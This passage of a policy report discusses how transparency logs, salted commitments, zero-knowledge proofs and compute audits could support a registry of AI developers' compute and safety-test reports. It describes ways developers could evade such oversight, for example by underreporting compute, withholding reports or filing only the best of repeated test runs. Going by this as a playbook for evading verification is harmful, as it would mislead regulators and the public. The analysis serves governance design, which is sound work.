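| Sends a signed refusal with a reason | The refusal, which it can publish or challenge in court |
| Doesn't answer | Nothing signed by the operator |

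In the second case, the evaluator holds proof of misconduct that the operator itself signed. This kind of Merkle tree has no short proof that an entry is missing, but the log has so few entries that anyone can download all the hashes and check. Readers may have to wait up to two days to be sure, because the latest tree head can itself be as old as the maximum merge delay.

A log operator is much harder to punish for adding entries late if it never issued receipts for them. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) describes a new certificate log whose timestamps implied that the operator had added some entries too late. The operator replied that it had never sent receipts for them. Chrome's deadline applies only to certificates for which the operator has issued a receipt, so an operator that withholds receipts can delay entries indefinitely without breaking that rule.

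An AI registry would therefore need a stricter rule. The operator should have to acknowledge every submission at once, then either add it to the log or send a signed refusal within the deadline. In case the operator doesn't acknowledge a submission, the registry could let filers submit through a witness. The witness would forward the sealed report, record the time and testify if the operator never answered. This testimony would not be mathematical proof, but it would be hard to dismiss if several independent witnesses agreed.

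A receipt also has to survive a power cut. Beshane measured the slowdown from storing a record safely on disk before signing the receipt. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and the computer's capacity fell from about 27,000 to 242 requests per second. Even at that speed, a registry could process a year's 216 reports in less than a second.

Filers also have to check their receipts. Feisty Duck reports that one certificate log, Sabre, issued a number of receipts with invalid signatures, and that some of the companies that received them didn't check them before putting them into certificates that websites then used. An evaluator that learned its receipt was invalid only when it needed it in court would be in a similar position to one with no receipt.

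### The logs of website certificates

The rules for those receipts come from Certificate Transparency, the largest working precedent for this design. A website's certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a cryptographic key belongs to a web address. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor may get a valid certificate for another organisation's site. Logging lets the site's owner discover a certificate it never ordered, though it doesn't prevent the certificate from being issued. According to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), such certificates usually went unnoticed before the logs existed. Since then, the logs have helped expose several untrustworthy authorities, which have lost their trusted status.

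Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, including a third party that came across it. But the operator accepts the certificate only if a chain of signatures leads back to an authority on the log's list, because otherwise spammers could fill the log with worthless certificates.

An AI registry could do the same by accepting any report that a recognised developer or evaluator has signed, whoever submits it. An employee at Birch could then file an evaluator's signed report that Birch had withheld. The registry would need a separate channel for employees' unsigned accounts of what had happened.

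Operating a log is much more restricted. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator has to apply, declare that it is organisationally independent of the existing operators, and pass a period of monitoring. The operator may reject some submissions, such as expired certificates, if it has said so in its application. Google continues to monitor the log afterwards. *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023) explains how Google measures compliance with its 99% uptime requirement. The Chrome team can remove a log at any time and for any reason. Of the four roles, the operators are Executives and the Chrome team is the Czar.

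Google also asks operators to accept certificates from a special test authority so that it can monitor their merge delays. An auditor could similarly send dummy reports to an AI registry. These would reveal an operator that was slow to log every report, but not one that delayed only embarrassing reports, unless the dummy reports looked real.

Certificate Transparency logs have failed fairly often. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log.

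| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Operator issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 |
| Operator added entries too late | 5 |
| Log was unavailable for several days | 5 |
| Operator signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 |
| Lost data, an inconsistent entry or a stolen key | 3 |

Ayer's list of causes contains no case of deliberate deception by an operator, although four causes are unknown. Most of the known causes were engineering mistakes. Six failures arose because operators issued receipts before adding the entries, and another six because they kept the log in an unsuitable kind of database. Careless testing made some tree heads inconsistent. In 2016, one operator used a log's key for a test log as well, and in 2020, another connected a test log to a live system, which ruined two logs. These accidents produced the same evidence as deliberately keeping a second version of the log would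 have. An AI registry should therefore decide in advance how to treat inconsistent tree heads, under a rule that doesn't require proof of what the operator intended.

Ayer recommends that operators issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. With one entry every 41 hours, an AI registry could easily do this. It would still need the immediate acknowledgement, because otherwise an operator could avoid its deadline by never signing the tree head.

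A single flipped bit can damage a log beyond repair. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and found that their root didn't match the one the operator had signed. One bit in the hash of one entry had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't fix the log, and it stopped accepting entries. To fix it, the operator would have had to find a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or sign a second root for the same number of entries, which would have been equivocation.

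Web users weren't affected, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. An AI registry with a single log wouldn't have this protection. The registry could instead record every report in two logs run by different operators, perhaps one American and one European. Each developer would then send its 36 reports a year to two addresses instead of one. The registry should also have a procedure for closing a damaged log, with the last valid tree head becoming the first entry in the replacement log.

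A second log would also reduce the operator's power to stop all model releases. Chrome used to require a receipt from at least one of Google's own logs. A commenter in the forum thread *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* calls this a single point of failure and recalls that an outage of Google's logs in 2018 brought down Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority. If a law required developers to get a receipt from one regulator's log before releasing a model, an outage of that log could delay every release.

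### How browsers enforce logging

Certificate authorities adopted the logs partly under pressure from Google. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, describes Google's plan as partly a game of chicken. Chrome would eventually reject certificates that weren't in the logs, but if too many websites had such certificates, users would abandon Chrome. Google therefore accepted technical compromises that made logging easier, so that most authorities would join before the deadline.

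Chrome checks for receipts when it connects to a website. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* usually requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three logs for a longer-lasting certificate, with at least two different operators among the logs. A certificate without receipts doesn't work in Chrome, but an authority that issues one doesn't break the policy.

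Pressure to log certificates publicly has grown since. DigiCert (2026), one of the largest certificate authorities, announced that from June 2026 it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, because of a separate Chrome policy. The draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) would build public logging into the certificate itself.

### Logs for supply chains and AI evidence

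In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, extended the idea beyond certificates by publishing a general design for transparency logs in supply chains, known as SCITT. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues focus on software but write that the design suits statements about any supply chain. An issuer signs a statement about a product, and a "transparency service" adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service can check the receipt offline.

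Much of this would fit an AI registry without changes. If a report is too sensitive to send to the service, the issuer can sign and register the report's hash instead. Several issuers can make conflicting statements about the same product, so Cedar and the evaluator could both file results for Cedar-5. An issuer can correct a statement by registering a new one, and can register the same statement with several services.

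SCITT also requires the service to record its own admission rules in the log and to apply the latest recorded version. If the regulator stopped accepting reports from outside evaluators in 2028, the change would appear in sequence with the other log entries. Auditors must be able to repeat the checks on every statement the service accepted. The standard has no equivalent requirement for statements the service rejected, so a registry would have to add its own rule about signed refusals.

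Unlike receipts from certificate logs, SCITT receipts contain an inclusion proof instead of a promise to add the entry later. The service must register a statement before it releases the receipt. This gives readers stronger evidence, but a filer has no receipt to show while its report waits in a queue. An example proof in the standard, for a log of eight entries, contains three hashes, like the insurer's proof above.

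If somebody steals the key that a service uses to sign receipts, the service is allowed to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This provision would be risky for a registry of AI reports, because a regulator could claim a theft to get rid of recent entries. Witnesses would still have the later tree heads, so the regulator couldn't do this secretly, but the registry's rules should require it to publish every entry it removes and give the filers a chance to register them again.

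An individual's draft posted with the IETF (2026) in August describes another arrangement, in which an organisation keeps its own log and may register only its checkpoints (summaries of the log's state) with a SCITT service. This way, each AI developer could keep a detailed log of its training and testing and give the regulator just one hash a day. The regulator could later demand the underlying records and check whether the developer had changed them since.

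The 2026 proposals for logs of AI evidence mostly concern such detailed records. Zhang's log runs on a user's own computer and records what AI agents do there. Beshane's log records each decision made by a program that applies a policy to requests sent to an AI system. Kao describes fixed-size records for regulated work such as clinical trials, so that an entry's length doesn't reveal what kind of event it describes. Each proposal has a single author and a prototype, and none includes a test of a log shared by competing companies. The prototypes show that the cryptography is fast and takes little computation.

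AI companies already use related tools. Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software and logging the signatures, says its tools have been used to sign models in Nvidia's NGC catalogue since July 2025. These signatures help users confirm who published a model file, but they don't show how much computing went into the model or which tests it failed.

### No browser for AI models

Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers may register only some of their statements, or none, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt. Browsers apply this rule to certificates. No equivalent check exists for AI models, and an unreported model works as well as a reported one.

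Large buyers could take over part of the role. A government department or an insurer could refuse any model whose safety-test report lacks a receipt, much as McKernon and colleagues wanted businesses to check that a model was registered before using it. If the buyer receives the model's weights, it can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the report. But customers usually use frontier models over the internet without receiving the weights, so they would have to trust Cedar's claim that the model they are using is the version the evaluator tested.

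The threat to refuse models without receipts would also be less credible than Chrome's was. Chrome could reject the few websites that still had unlogged certificates because its users would hardly miss them. If only six companies make frontier models, a department that relies on Elm's model can't easily drop it over a missing receipt.

Problems would also be harder to notice in a log of training runs than in a log of website certificates. The owner of a website knows which certificates it has ordered, so it can recognise a false one in the log. Nobody outside Birch has a similar list of Birch's training runs. A rival or a journalist reading the log would see that Birch had filed 26 reports, but could not easily tell that one of them left out a run.

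For public releases, a law could replace the browser by requiring a receipt for the safety-test report before release, much as New York requires a disclosure statement. This wouldn't cover a model that Birch trains and uses only internally, because it is never released. For those models, Birch would need a duty to report the training run itself, and the regulator would need a way to find unreported runs.

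## Can rivals share a ledger without showing each other their reports?

In a log kept by a regulator, only the regulator needs to read the reports, and witnesses see nothing but hashes. A consortium of developers has a harder problem, because a validator normally has to see an entry to check it, so validators can check less as the developers hide more from each other. *Private Data Collections* (Natarajan, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Ethereum and some business ledgers, every computer that keeps the record runs every submission, which exposes the data to all of them. If the six developers used such a ledger, Birch's five rivals would see its compute report every two weeks.

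### What to hide, and from whom

In 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to be open about how they assess risks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considered what this promise might mean for each thing a company knows before a large training run.

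| Information | What rivals or attackers could learn | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of training | Costs and the likely release date | Evaluators and cyber agencies planning their work; schools and job centres |
| Compute | Costs and likely capabilities | Regulators applying thresholds; anyone estimating capabilities or energy use |
| Training data | Sources that rivals lack | Officials looking for biological data; people whose work the data may include |
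| Location and size of data centres | Costs and targets for attack | Governments |
| Security measures | Weak points | Governments in full, the public in outline |

Belfield mostly leaves others to weigh the tradeoffs, but he would share full details of security measures only with trusted parties such as governments. He also expects less trouble with competition law if companies share information with the public or a government than if they share it with a few chosen competitors.

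Test results need similar sorting. Customers and insurers have good reason to know that Cedar-5 gave dangerous answers to 3 of 40 questions, but the answers themselves might help somebody make a pathogen. Compute reports can also reveal methods, since the "stage" field would show rivals how Birch divides its computing between initial training and later refinement. A registry should be able to show different fields to different readers.

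### Guessing a hidden number

Birch could send its full report to the regulator and put only a hash of it on the shared ledger. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but a rival can guess what the report says and check whether the guess has the same hash.

Suppose Birch files the hash of its running total, rounded to three significant digits, and everyone knows the total is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸. There are 900 three-digit figures from 1.00 to 9.99 and three powers of ten, so the total has only 2,700 possible values. At a million hashes per second, Elm can hash all of them in less than three milliseconds and find that 3.60 × 10²⁵ matches.

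Hashing the whole report barely helps. Elm knows the dates and probably the model's name, and once it has cracked the previous report, it can calculate the fortnight's figure from the running total. If it allows for 500 possible chip counts, five chip types and three training stages, it has about 20 million combinations to try, which takes 20 seconds. A test score out of 40 has only 41 possible values.

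After a security test of its Fabric platform, Hyperledger (2019) warned of this attack because businesses tend to store highly structured data. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the board of EU privacy regulators (EDPB), also generally consider plain hashes insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain.

Birch can stop the guessing by adding a salt, a random 256-bit number that it keeps secret, and filing the hash of the report and salt together. This makes the hash a commitment, a published value that ties Birch to its report without revealing it. Elm now has to guess the salt as well, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible salts for each of the 2,700 figures. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying every salt with just one figure would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. Even trying every salt with every figure would leave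 Elm with about 1,700 candidates, because if the hash function behaves like a random one, about 63% of the wrong figures will also match the commitment with some salt.

Birch can't switch to a lower figure later either. It would need a second combination of report and salt with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find.

Each report needs a new random salt. According to the documentation of Midnight, a blockchain with tools for confidential data, randomness also hides whether two entries are equal. Without a new salt, two reports of "no large runs" would have the same hash, and rivals would recognise the second from the first.

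Salts also create a loophole. The EDPB recommends them partly because, once an organisation deletes the salt and the original data, the hash left on the ledger should no longer reveal anything about a person. A developer could delete both to escape a bad report, and claim to have lost the salt. The regulator should therefore receive each report with its salt on the day of filing, check both against the ledger and keep a copy. This would also stop Birch from recording a hash of gibberish instead of a real report.

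The developers could instead put encrypted reports on the ledger and give the regulator the key. But the EDPB warns that on a blockchain kept indefinitely, even perfectly implemented encryption will be "overtaken by time". Anyone who kept a copy could eventually read the full reports, including Cedar's three answers. A 32-byte commitment doesn't contain the report, so someone who broke it could at most confirm a guess about what the report says.

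### Private collections in Fabric

Hyperledger Fabric already automates most of this with "private data collections", which Natarajan and colleagues helped build. In an AI registry, each developer could have a collection that it shares with the regulator:

1. Birch sends its report and salt to its own computer and the regulator's.
2. Both computers calculate the hash and sign it.
3. Birch submits the hash and signatures to the computers that put entries in order, which never see the report.
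4. All the developers' validators check the signatures and record the hash.
5. The regulator's computer compares its copy of the report with the recorded hash.

Natarajan and colleagues tested four business applications and found that private collections reduced Fabric's peak speed by 3% to 14%, a slowdown that wouldn't matter to an AI registry. Competitors already use the feature. GSBN, a consortium of eight large shipping carriers and terminal operators, keeps customs declarations and other documents confidential with it, and has processed more than a million shipments.

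The rivals' validators can confirm that Birch and the regulator signed the same hash on a certain date, but not that the report is complete or plausible. If Birch and the regulator conspired, they could record the hash of a false report, and the other developers couldn't tell. The regulator could also leak the report, since Fabric can restrict who receives data but can't control what recipients do with it.

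If the reports were hidden and all the evaluator's entries looked alike, Cedar's allies couldn't pick out its worst report to block, although they could still block everything it filed. But hiding the reports would also prevent other developers from leaking one that was blocked.

### What the timing gives away

A commitment hides what a report contains, but the ledger still shows who filed it and when. If Birch filed compute reports only during large runs, rivals could use its first and last commitments to tell when a run began and ended. Five safety-test commitments from Cedar in one week would suggest that a release was near.

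The list of recipients can be just as revealing. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that every member of a Fabric network can see which organisations belong to a collection, and so who shares a private entry. If Cedar shared a report with an evaluator that specialises in pathogens, rivals could guess the report's subject.

Fixed filing dates solve most of this for compute reports. All six developers could file every second Friday, and those with no large run would file a commitment to a statement that they had none. These dummy entries look like the others because commitments have the same length whatever they contain. The total stays at 156 entries a year, since the developers were already going to file every two weeks.

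Safety tests come in bursts, so hiding them with dummies takes more entries. If a major release involves five tests, each developer would have to file five test commitments every fortnight, or 130 a year instead of 10. The registry would then hold 936 entries a year, 720 of them dummies, instead of 216. At two kilobytes each, all the entries would still take up less than two megabytes a year.

A tidier option would be for each developer to bundle its reports every second Friday in a Merkle tree with eight slots: one for its compute report and seven for test reports, with random numbers in any empty slots. It would give each report its own salt and file only the root of the tree. The six developers together would then file 156 entries a year, fewer than if they filed each report openly. To reveal one report later, a developer would need to show only that report, its salt and three hashes from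 the tree.

The main drawback is that a test result would take up to two weeks to go on record, and one week on average. Weekly filing would halve the delay and double the number of entries to 312.

Outside evaluators could file on the same dates without naming the developer, although this wouldn't help an evaluator with a single client. Filing dates also can't hide what rivals can see elsewhere. Belfield expects the locations of frontier training to become increasingly obvious, because data centres keep growing and satellite images can show their power supplies. It probably isn't worth spending much to hide the existence of a very large run.

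### Checking a report without reading it

Developers who want more than a hidden report and a regulator's signature have three main options: separate ledgers for smaller groups, secure hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs.

**Separate channels.** Fabric lets some members of a network set up a channel, a separate ledger that only they can see. Validators in the channel read and check everything on it. Each developer could have its own channel with the regulator. But then Birch and the regulator would hold the only copies of Birch's record and could rewrite it together, which is what a shared ledger should prevent. They would have to publish the channel's latest hash on a common ledger to restore that protection.

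Channels also multiply quickly if developers want to share certain findings with chosen partners, since six companies can form 57 groups of two or more. Hyperledger Fabric's *Private data* recommends channels when a whole ledger must stay within a group, and collections when everyone should see that an entry exists but only some members should read it. An AI registry needs collections because it fits the second case.

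**Secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. In a registry, such a program could decrypt Birch's report, check that every field is filled in, compare the number of operations with the number of chips, and add up the running total. It would release only a commitment and the word "valid".

Rivals need to know that the approved program ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how the processor signs a statement containing a hash of the program and a random number chosen by the checker. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the hash matches the approved program, and that the random number is the one it sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

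The same method could keep Cedar's weights secret from the evaluator during a safety test, and the evaluator's questions secret from Cedar. The processor could sign a record of which model answered which questions, though, as Bicakci stresses, such a record wouldn't show that the test was a good one.

Secure hardware is fast enough for large language models, and Microsoft already offers a service that runs them this way. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and a developer outside the United States might hesitate to trust Intel or AMD, two American companies that make such processors. Natarajan and colleagues also point to known side-channel weaknesses, which let attackers infer secrets from signs such as a program's timing. These weaknesses matter more among rivals, because if Elm ran a validator in its own data centre, it would have physical access to a machine processing Birch's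 report. A regulator or neutral company should host the machines instead.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It can often build on commitments that allow arithmetic. A Pedersen commitment to a figure x with salt r is gˣhʳ, where g and h are public numbers and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying two commitments adds up the hidden figures and the salts:

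gᵃhʳ × gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ

Suppose Birch measures its computing in units of 10²³ operations and used 120 units in each of its first three fortnights. It files a commitment for each fortnight and a fourth for the running total of 360, using the sum of the first three salts as the fourth salt. Rivals can multiply the first three commitments and check that the result equals the fourth, without learning any of the figures.

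The regulator could use the same method to publish the industry's total computing. It would add up the six developers' figures and their salts, and publish only the two sums. Anyone could then check the sums against the six commitments. The industry association in Chaum's example could have shown this way that it had added correctly.

Birch can also prove that its total doesn't exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 1,000 units. It has to show that 1,000 − 360, which is 640, isn't negative. In binary, 640 is 1010000000. Birch commits to each of the ten digits and proves in zero knowledge that each is either 0 or 1. Rivals then check that the committed digits, multiplied by 512, 256, 128 and so on, add up to 1,000 minus the committed total. A similar proof for the 360 rules out a negative total. An ordinary computer can do all this in less than a second.

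Companies already use zero-knowledge proofs with private collections. Natarajan and colleagues describe MediLedger, a project in which 24 companies, including Pfizer, track prescription drugs and use the proofs to confirm that products are authentic without revealing prices. Pedersen commitments have a drawback for a long-lived registry, because someone with a quantum computer could open one to any figure they chose. Birch could guard against this by also filing a salted hash.

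### Proving what a model answered

Proving that a hidden model gave certain answers takes far more work, because the proof has to cover all the arithmetic inside the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that needs almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one text of 2,048 tokens. Checking such proofs takes milliseconds to a few seconds.

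Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters were still prohibitively expensive. In August, the company Attestable launched a system that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels these results alpha, and the system works with texts up to about 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026), published a month later, concludes that the technique needs more research before it can work for frontier models, and finds that none of the four vendors in its sample offers it.

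That conclusion is about commercial services, which would have to produce a proof with every answer. A registry needs proofs for only 60 test reports a year. If Cedar-5 answered each of the 40 questions with 1,000 tokens, a proof at Attestable's speed would take about 13 minutes for a 31-billion-parameter model. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger would take about 21 chip-hours, although it would need many chips to fit in memory. Cedar could easily do that ten times a year. Tests in which a model works as an agent for hours would need much more computation and exceed the length limit.

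Attestable's system also rounds numbers inside the model to integers, so Cedar would have to show that the rounded model behaves like the one its customers use. Proving how a developer trained a model is even harder.

| Method | What rival validators can check | Whom they must trust | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted commitments | Who filed, and when | The regulator, which reads the report | Yes |
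| Separate channels | Nothing, unless they belong to the channel | The channel's members | Yes |
| Secure hardware | That an approved program checked the report | The chip's manufacturer and the machine's host | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs about figures | Sums and thresholds | Nobody, if the cryptography holds | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs about answers | That a particular model gave them | Nobody, if the cryptography holds | Only for smaller models |

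For 216 reports a year, salted commitments and a regulator that reads the originals would probably be enough. Proofs of sums and thresholds would be easy to add, and would be especially useful to foreign developers that don't trust the regulator's arithmetic. Secure hardware makes most sense for safety tests, where the developer and the evaluator both have information to keep secret.

### Opening the reports later

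Many secrets become less valuable with time. Rivals would watch Birch's computing closely during a training run, but much less closely a year after the model's release. The registry could publish test scores at release and compute figures twelve months later, and never publish the pathogen questions. If Birch commits to each field separately, using a different salt for each, it can disclose the compute figure without revealing how many chips it used.

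To open a commitment in court, Birch hands over the report and the salt, and an expert hashes them and compares the result with the ledger. If Birch refuses, the regulator can supply its own copy.

Developers that don't trust one regulator to keep their secrets until the agreed date could encrypt the reports, store them off the ledger and divide the key among several trustees. Suppose the key is the number 7. Birch draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each of three trustees one point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone fits every possible key. With a parabola, it takes three trustees. If any three of five trustees can open the reports, three could also conspire to open them early or prevent the release by refusing to take part.

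Sometimes an auditor needs only an answer about the data, so the developer can keep the data itself hidden. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits cryptographically to its training data and weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on the data or weights and receive the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. A regulator might use this to check whether the training data contained certain genetic sequences.

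Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed applying timed disclosure to the models themselves. Tang (2026), in *Safety cases we can check together*, starts from the problem that outsiders can't confirm that the model they use is the one that inspectors tested. The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of every version it deploys, as part of the model's identifier. The model must run deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same output.
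2. Secure hardware records the safety tests, with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a schedule for its release fixed in advance. The release might come, for example, once public models already surpass it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then check the hash and rerun the tests.

Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model produced particular answers.

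The first step would supply the exact model version that Cedar's safety-test report needs. The hash doesn't need a salt, because nobody can guess billions of unpublished weights. It should also cover the system's settings and filters, because they also affect how the deployed system behaves. Rivals would see how often Cedar updated its model. Fixed filing dates couldn't hide this, because customers would need each new hash immediately.

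The escrow is the riskiest part. The stored copies would attract thieves, and somebody would have to decide when public models had caught up. Cedar would have a commercial reason to say that they hadn't. The list of tracked risks might also omit a danger discovered only after the weights were public, when nobody could take them back. Cedar and the regulator could avoid that last problem by never releasing the weights. If anyone disputed the result, a court's expert could rerun the 40 questions on the stored copy inside secure hardware.

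## Can a ledger show that a report is true, or that none is missing?

If a stored copy of Cedar-5 exists, an expert can check a disputed test result by running the test again. Nobody can cheaply repeat a large training run, and nobody can repeat a test without knowing that it took place. For most entries, readers of the registry have to worry about three separate properties:

- integrity: nobody has altered or removed the report since it entered the ledger
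- truth: the report was accurate when the filer submitted it
- completeness: the filer has submitted every report it should have

Ledgers protect the integrity of filed reports. If Birch files a running total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and tries to lower it a year later, every design discussed so far exposes the change, because someone else holds the original figure or a hash that depends on it.

But suppose Birch writes 0.9 × 10²⁵ in the first place. The ledger then preserves the false figure. If Birch never files a report on the run, there is nothing to preserve. Changing who may append entries doesn't solve either problem by itself, because neither strangers on a public chain nor Birch's rivals have seen inside its data centres. A regulator that only keeps the log knows only what Birch has told it. Receipts and deadlines can prove that an operator dropped a report that was submitted, but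 they can't prove that a developer should have submitted a report it never filed.

A developer can also mislead readers with a true report by leaving out worse results. Suppose Cedar-5 has a 7.5% chance of answering each of the 40 questions dangerously, so that a test finds three dangerous answers on average. If Cedar runs the test ten times and files only the best result, there is about an 87% chance that the report will show at most one dangerous answer.

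### Counting operations

The registry needs a rule for counting compute before anyone can call a reported figure false. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If Birch did this throughout its run, its chips would do about a third more arithmetic, and it could honestly report either 3.6 × 10²⁵ or 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The registry would also have to decide whether to count trial runs that Birch abandons and computing it uses to generate training data with an older model.

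Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities could create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make gaming harder without discouraging companies from reducing risks. An AI registry could record its counting rule in the ledger with a version number, so later readers know which rule a figure followed.

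Even with a clear rule, the rough check against hardware can miss a false report. Birch could claim that its chips ran at 30% of top speed instead of 40% and report 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations for a fortnight instead of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Readers who know only the number of chips couldn't detect the lie. Birch's reported total would then cross California's threshold in the twelfth report instead of the ninth, six weeks late.

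### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A compute report covers one training run or, at most, the developer's large runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers account for all their computing. Each company would regularly disclose how much went to purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would verify the figures. The disclosures are mainly meant to let companies prove they are slowing down, but a registry could use them without limiting anyone's computing.

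Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, and links to any AI agents that started them or that they started.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and the company estimates how much of its computing sat idle.
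3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one made-up disclosure, 64% of a company's computing goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% sits idle.

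Such an account is harder to fake than Birch's fortnightly report because the shares have to add up. To hide a training run, Birch would have to disguise it as something else. This is risky because the random sample favours projects that use more computing. If a tenth of the computing in the "not capabilities" class were a hidden run, 30 samples would have about a 96% chance of including part of it. Birch could still describe that part misleadingly, so the auditor would also need to see the code.

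Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their own scheme, five on the logging and two on the step from the log to the published figures. They are especially concerned about companies moving work to outside computers and misclassifying research, because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. Staff may drift towards whatever the categories reward. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

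They conclude that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate from a proposal, not a rate measured in an audit. In a blog post introducing the proposal under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

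A registry that only recorded computing would put developers under less pressure than a cap, so the basic procedure might be enough. It could also skip the classification, which is the most subjective step. An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests another way to avoid that step for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from a set share of their computing. They could still use that share to improve capabilities, but their competitors would get the benefits for free.

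Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the computing it can see was used as the company says, and checking that there is no other computing. A workload log helps with the first check, especially if Birch files a daily hash of it, but a job that Birch ran outside the logging system would not appear in the log.

### Evidence from the training run

An auditor who reads a log still has to trust whoever wrote it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that produces evidence while the training is under way. (These "witnesses" are certificates and have nothing to do with the witnesses that countersign a log.) Training consists of a long series of small updates to a model's weights, and the software records each one:

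1. It takes a short fingerprint of the weights before the update, and a hash of the data for that update.
2. After the update, it takes another fingerprint.
3. It signs the record and adds it to a hash chain.
4. For a random 1% of updates, it repeats the calculation and checks that it leads to the recorded result.

Checking a random 1% of training updates is very likely to catch substantial cheating. A single false update has a 99% chance of escaping, but the chance that every false update escapes falls to 37% for 100 of them and 1% for 460. In tests, Liu and Sharma detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of training data that were large enough to affect a model's behaviour. They also tried to change a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but the software detected every meaningful change.

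The largest model in these experiments had about 2 billion parameters. Training it took at most 19% longer than usual and needed at most 11% more memory. If the same overhead applied to Birch's fortnight of training, which costs about $17 million, the certificate would add up to $3 million. That is far more than any ledger would cost, but the certificate might provide more assurance. A regulator that knows the size of the model could calculate the number of operations from the updates and the data, without relying on Birch's own total.

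Liu and Sharma designed the system for researchers who want others to believe their results, and consider it ready for academic and open-weight models. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't copy or modify a deliberately obscured program running on the trainer's own computers. Frontier developers would be much more capable of doing so than those researchers, because they employ many of the world's best programmers and could use AI models to help them. Zero-knowledge proofs of training wouldn't need this assumption, but Liu and Sharma say they are usually too slow to be practical.

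The certificate also covers only the run that produced it. Birch could file a flawless certificate for Birch-7 and train Birch-8 in another building.

### Chips, network taps and sensors

Equipment that the developer doesn't control could help with both problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states might check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. A verifier would have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed, that each known data centre had no undeclared uses, and that there were no hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways to find evidence for these checks.

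| Source of evidence | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity | Severe security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
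| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie without getting caught |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

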